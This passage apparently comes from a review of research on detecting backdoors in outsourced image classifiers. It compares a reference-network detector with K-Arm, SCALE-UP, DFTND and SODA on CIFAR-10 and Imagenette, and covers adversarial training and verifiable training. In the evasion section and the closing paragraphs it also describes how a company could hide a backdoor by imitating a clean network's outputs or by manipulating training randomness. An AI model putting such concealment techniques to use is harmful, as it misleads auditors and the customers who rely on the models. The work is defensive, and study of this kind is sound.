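### Results on CIFAR-10 and Imagenette

Berta and colleagues compared their method with several detectors on standard networks and on networks with adversarial training, which makes a network resist small pixel changes. The table gives Youden's J for each. The fractions are the largest pixel changes covered by the adversarial training, on a scale from 0 to 1. They also tested their method with ModelDiff, an existing measure of similarity between models, in place of their own distance. For SCALE-UP and Ex-Ray, the table shows the best result from the image sets they tried.

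| Method | CIFAR-10, standard | CIFAR-10, 4/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Imagenette, standard | Imagenette, 4/255 | Imagenette, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference networks, test images | 0.86 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| Reference networks, adversarial images | 0.86 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| Reference networks, inverted images | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
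| ModelDiff | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.29 | 0.79 | 0.64 |
| K-Arm | 0.36 | 0.00 | −0.07 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| SCALE-UP | 0.43 | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.50 | 0.21 | 0.36 |
| Ex-Ray | – | – | – | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| DFTND | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | – | – | – |
| SODA | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.64 | – | – | – |

Each column covers 28 networks, so a J of 0.86 means 26 correct answers and 1.00 means 28. K-Arm's J of 0.36 on standard CIFAR-10 networks means 19 correct answers, which is barely better than guessing. K-Arm searches for small patterns, and pictures of fruit share none.

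The gap between the reference method and most of the others is too large for small samples to explain, but the top scores are probably somewhat optimistic. Berta and colleagues tried 100 combinations of distance, aggregation and image set, and chose their preferred distance and aggregation after seeing the results on four of the six groups of networks in the table. The other detectors, except ModelDiff, also had less information because they did not compare the suspect with clean networks trained on the same data. However, SCALE-UP had one advantage, because Berta and colleagues chose its threshold on the same networks that they scored.

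DFTND needs no clean images at all. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Practical Detection of Trojan Neural Networks*, assumed that a backdoor creates a shortcut that any input can use. The detector therefore starts with an arbitrary image x, or even random noise, and looks for a small change that excites the neurons before the final layer:

maximise over m, t and w: Σ wᵢ rᵢ((1 − m)x + m t) − λ‖m‖₁

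DFTND alters the image using the patch formula, with a mask m and a pattern t. The activation of neuron i is rᵢ, and the weights w, which add up to 1, let the search concentrate on a few neurons. DFTND then measures how much the alteration raises each class's score on average and reports a backdoor if the increase for any class exceeds a threshold. On ten clean and ten backdoored networks per data set, with stamped shapes and watermarks as triggers, it reached an AUROC of about 0.99.

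On the CIFAR-10 networks with added categories, DFTND's highest score was 14, far below its threshold of 100, so it passed every network as clean. The added category offers no shortcut that a small stamp on an arbitrary image could exploit. But Berta and colleagues used only the default threshold, and a J of 0 there does not show whether a lower threshold would have separated clean and backdoored networks. DFTND also becomes less accurate when the attacker poisons little data. In the original tests, its AUROC fell to 0.70 when 0.5% of the data was poisoned, which is about eight times the share of green cars in CIFAR-10.

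### Why ask for adversarial training?

An ordinary customer might hesitate to request adversarial training, because it lowers accuracy on normal images. The authority can ignore this cost because nobody will use the network. The training solves

minimise over θ: Σ max ℓ(θ, x + δ, y), where no entry of δ exceeds ε in size

For each image x, the inner maximum finds the small pixel change δ that causes the largest error, and the network learns to give the correct label y despite it. In these experiments, ε was 4/255 or 8/255.

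Berta and colleagues recommend adversarial training because their detector performed better with it, but they do not explain why. One possible explanation is that adversarial training makes clean networks more alike, so a poisoned one is easier to notice. *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances* (2022) supports the first part of this explanation, reporting that after adversarial training on CIFAR-10, even networks with different architectures tend to be unaffected by the same changes to an image.

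Adversarial training also makes inverted images more informative. Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues altered one image until its activations matched those of another in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (2019). The result still looked like the first image when they used a standard network, but resembled the second when the network was adversarially trained. An image that activates a poisoned horse class is therefore more likely to show recognisable fruit if the model was adversarially trained.

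These explanations do not fit the scores well. With inverted images, J was 0.86 on CIFAR-10 with or without adversarial training. The perfect scores came from ordinary test images and adversarial ones. Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich (2025) found in *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* that stronger adversarial training made networks agree more often on inverted images but less often on ordinary ones. If closer agreement among clean networks fully explained the scores, J should have risen most with inverted images.

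Adversarial training may instead push poisoned networks further from clean ones, because it is a harder task and a network that also has to learn thousands of unrelated pictures may have to change more of its ordinary outputs. Comparing the distances among clean networks with the distances between clean and poisoned networks, before and after adversarial training, would show which explanation is right.

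The size of the benefit is also uncertain. With test images, the score rose from 0.86 to 1.00, a difference of two networks, and on Imagenette the increase disappeared at the stronger setting. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks also learned from a million extra generated images, so adversarial training was not the only difference between the two groups. Imagenette had no such extra data, and the score there with adversarial images rose from 0.71 to 1.00 at the weaker setting, a difference of four networks.

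### Other networks, other data and evasive companies

The main experiments used only ResNet-18. On CIFAR-10, with ordinary test images and no adversarial training, J was 1.00 for both a wider network of the same family and a vision transformer, and 0.86 for ConvNeXt.

Performance varied more across data sets. On Imagewoof, a collection of dog breeds, J was 0.43 with test images and 0.79 with adversarial images. On a face recognition task with 100 people, it was 0.50 with test images, 0.71 with training images and only 0.07 with inverted images. The added category in that task was another person's face, which resembles the normal data far more than fruit resembles horses. The face networks also had no adversarial training, which Berta and colleagues suggest may explain the poor result with inverted images.

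The authority can choose the data set and architecture, so it can avoid combinations that work badly. It can also use its own reference networks to select the test images. Once the authority had more than a few reference networks, training many more made little difference.

The reference method detected backdoored models more easily when every class had a different backdoor. This setup undermines SODA, which searches for an unusual class. On CIFAR-10, the reference method's J was 1.00 with every image set except random noise.

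A company that knows the method can try to make its poisoned network imitate a clean one. Berta and colleagues simulated this by training a clean network first and then penalising the poisoned one whenever its logits on ordinary images differed from the clean network's. This attack targets the comparison on test images. The comparison on inverted images resisted it better, because the company trains the two networks to agree only on ordinary data. The strongest imitation also weakened the backdoor, so the company had to give up some attack success for secrecy.

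In a mixed test of ordinary and imitation attacks on Imagenette, J was 0.72 with inverted images and 0.48 with test images when the authority had 180 reference networks. With 28 reference networks, the values were 0.68 and 0.39. K-Arm scored 0 and Ex-Ray at most 0.08. Universal Litmus Patterns, which trains a separate classifier to recognise backdoored networks, scored 0.28 with the 180 networks. Berta and colleagues prefer inverted images because they scored higher than test images in this mixed test, even though test images gave better results against a company that made no attempt to hide. A better imitation attack may still exist.

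### Why SODA's scores differ so much

SODA identified all 14 backdoors in Sun and colleagues' tests with no false alarms, but it scored only 0.07 on standard CIFAR-10 networks here. The results are compatible because the backdoors differ. A green car backdoor forces the network to connect car features with the label "frog", and SODA looks for the unusual neuron influence this connection creates.

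A network that learns to classify fruit as "horse" can develop new features for fruit and connect them to the horse class. An ordinary class with varied content may produce a similar pattern of influence, so the horse class may not stand out. The lack of a victim class cannot explain SODA's low score, because Berta and colleagues counted any alarm on a poisoned network as correct, even if SODA named the wrong classes. Poor tuning is not an obvious explanation either, because they used the best of the settings recommended for this architecture.

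Nobody has reported the opposite experiment, in which the reference method tries to detect a green car backdoor. Its signal on ordinary images would probably be weak. Suppose two clean networks have an average distance of 0.02 on the CIFAR-10 training images, with a standard deviation of 0.05. If a backdoor raised the distance to 1 on 30 green cars out of 50,000 images, the average would rise by about 3% and the standard deviation by about 11%. Normal variation between training runs could hide this change. Inverted images might work better, since a green car activates "frog" but looks nothing like a frog, but ten images per class might not include a green car.

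The authority could test for this attack more simply by checking which of its own correctly labelled training images the returned network gets wrong. A standard network usually reproduces nearly all the labels it was trained on, so 30 green cars classified as frogs would stand out. This check would be harder on adversarially trained networks because they make more errors on ordinary images.

### Who could use the method

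Berta and colleagues estimate that the procedure takes about 100 times as much computation as training one network. A customer who outsources training for lack of computing power could not run it, but an authority could use the same reference networks to test many companies. The test task has to remain secret, because a company that recognises it can return a clean network and continue to plant backdoors for other customers. A clean result is therefore stronger evidence about the network the authority received than about the company's other work.

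European authorities already have some of the powers this method requires. According to a summary on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, authorities that check products may acquire samples without identifying themselves. According to the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the EU's AI Act keeps those powers and adds access to the training data of high-risk AI systems. But access to the data is not enough, because if the data already contain green cars labelled "frog", every reference network trained on them will learn the same backdoor and the suspect network will look normal.

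The method also cannot judge a downloaded model whose training data are unknown, or a service built on a company's private data. An alarm does not identify the trigger or prove that anyone planted a backdoor, since a company that stopped training early to save money could also produce a network far from the references. Inverted images may give an investigator a clue, as the fruit-like horses did, but Berta and colleagues did not test how often people could identify the added category from them.

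### Repeating the training exactly

An auditor who could reproduce the training run exactly would not need a threshold. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) describes a method in which the company trains at higher numerical precision than the final network needs and records how it rounded certain intermediate results. An auditor with different hardware then copies those rounding decisions and should obtain identical weights. If the weights differ, a search through stored fingerprints of earlier versions of the model finds the step where the two runs diverged. The method worked across three types of graphics chip for ResNet-50, an image classifier with 23 million weights, and for a small language model.

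Repeating the training exactly would expose both added fruit and relabelled cars, because either would change the weights. But the company would have to keep special records, and asking for them could alert it to a mystery shopping test. Hawkeye may reduce the record-keeping, because it exactly reproduces the matrix multiplications of several NVIDIA chips on an ordinary processor if the auditor knows which chip the company used.

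The auditor must also control the random numbers used in training. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) proves, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that for some learning algorithms a company can hide a backdoor by manipulating only the randomness, while still using the prescribed data and training method. If the auditor repeated the training exactly with random numbers the company chose, the result would contain the same backdoor and confirm that the company had trained the model as prescribed.
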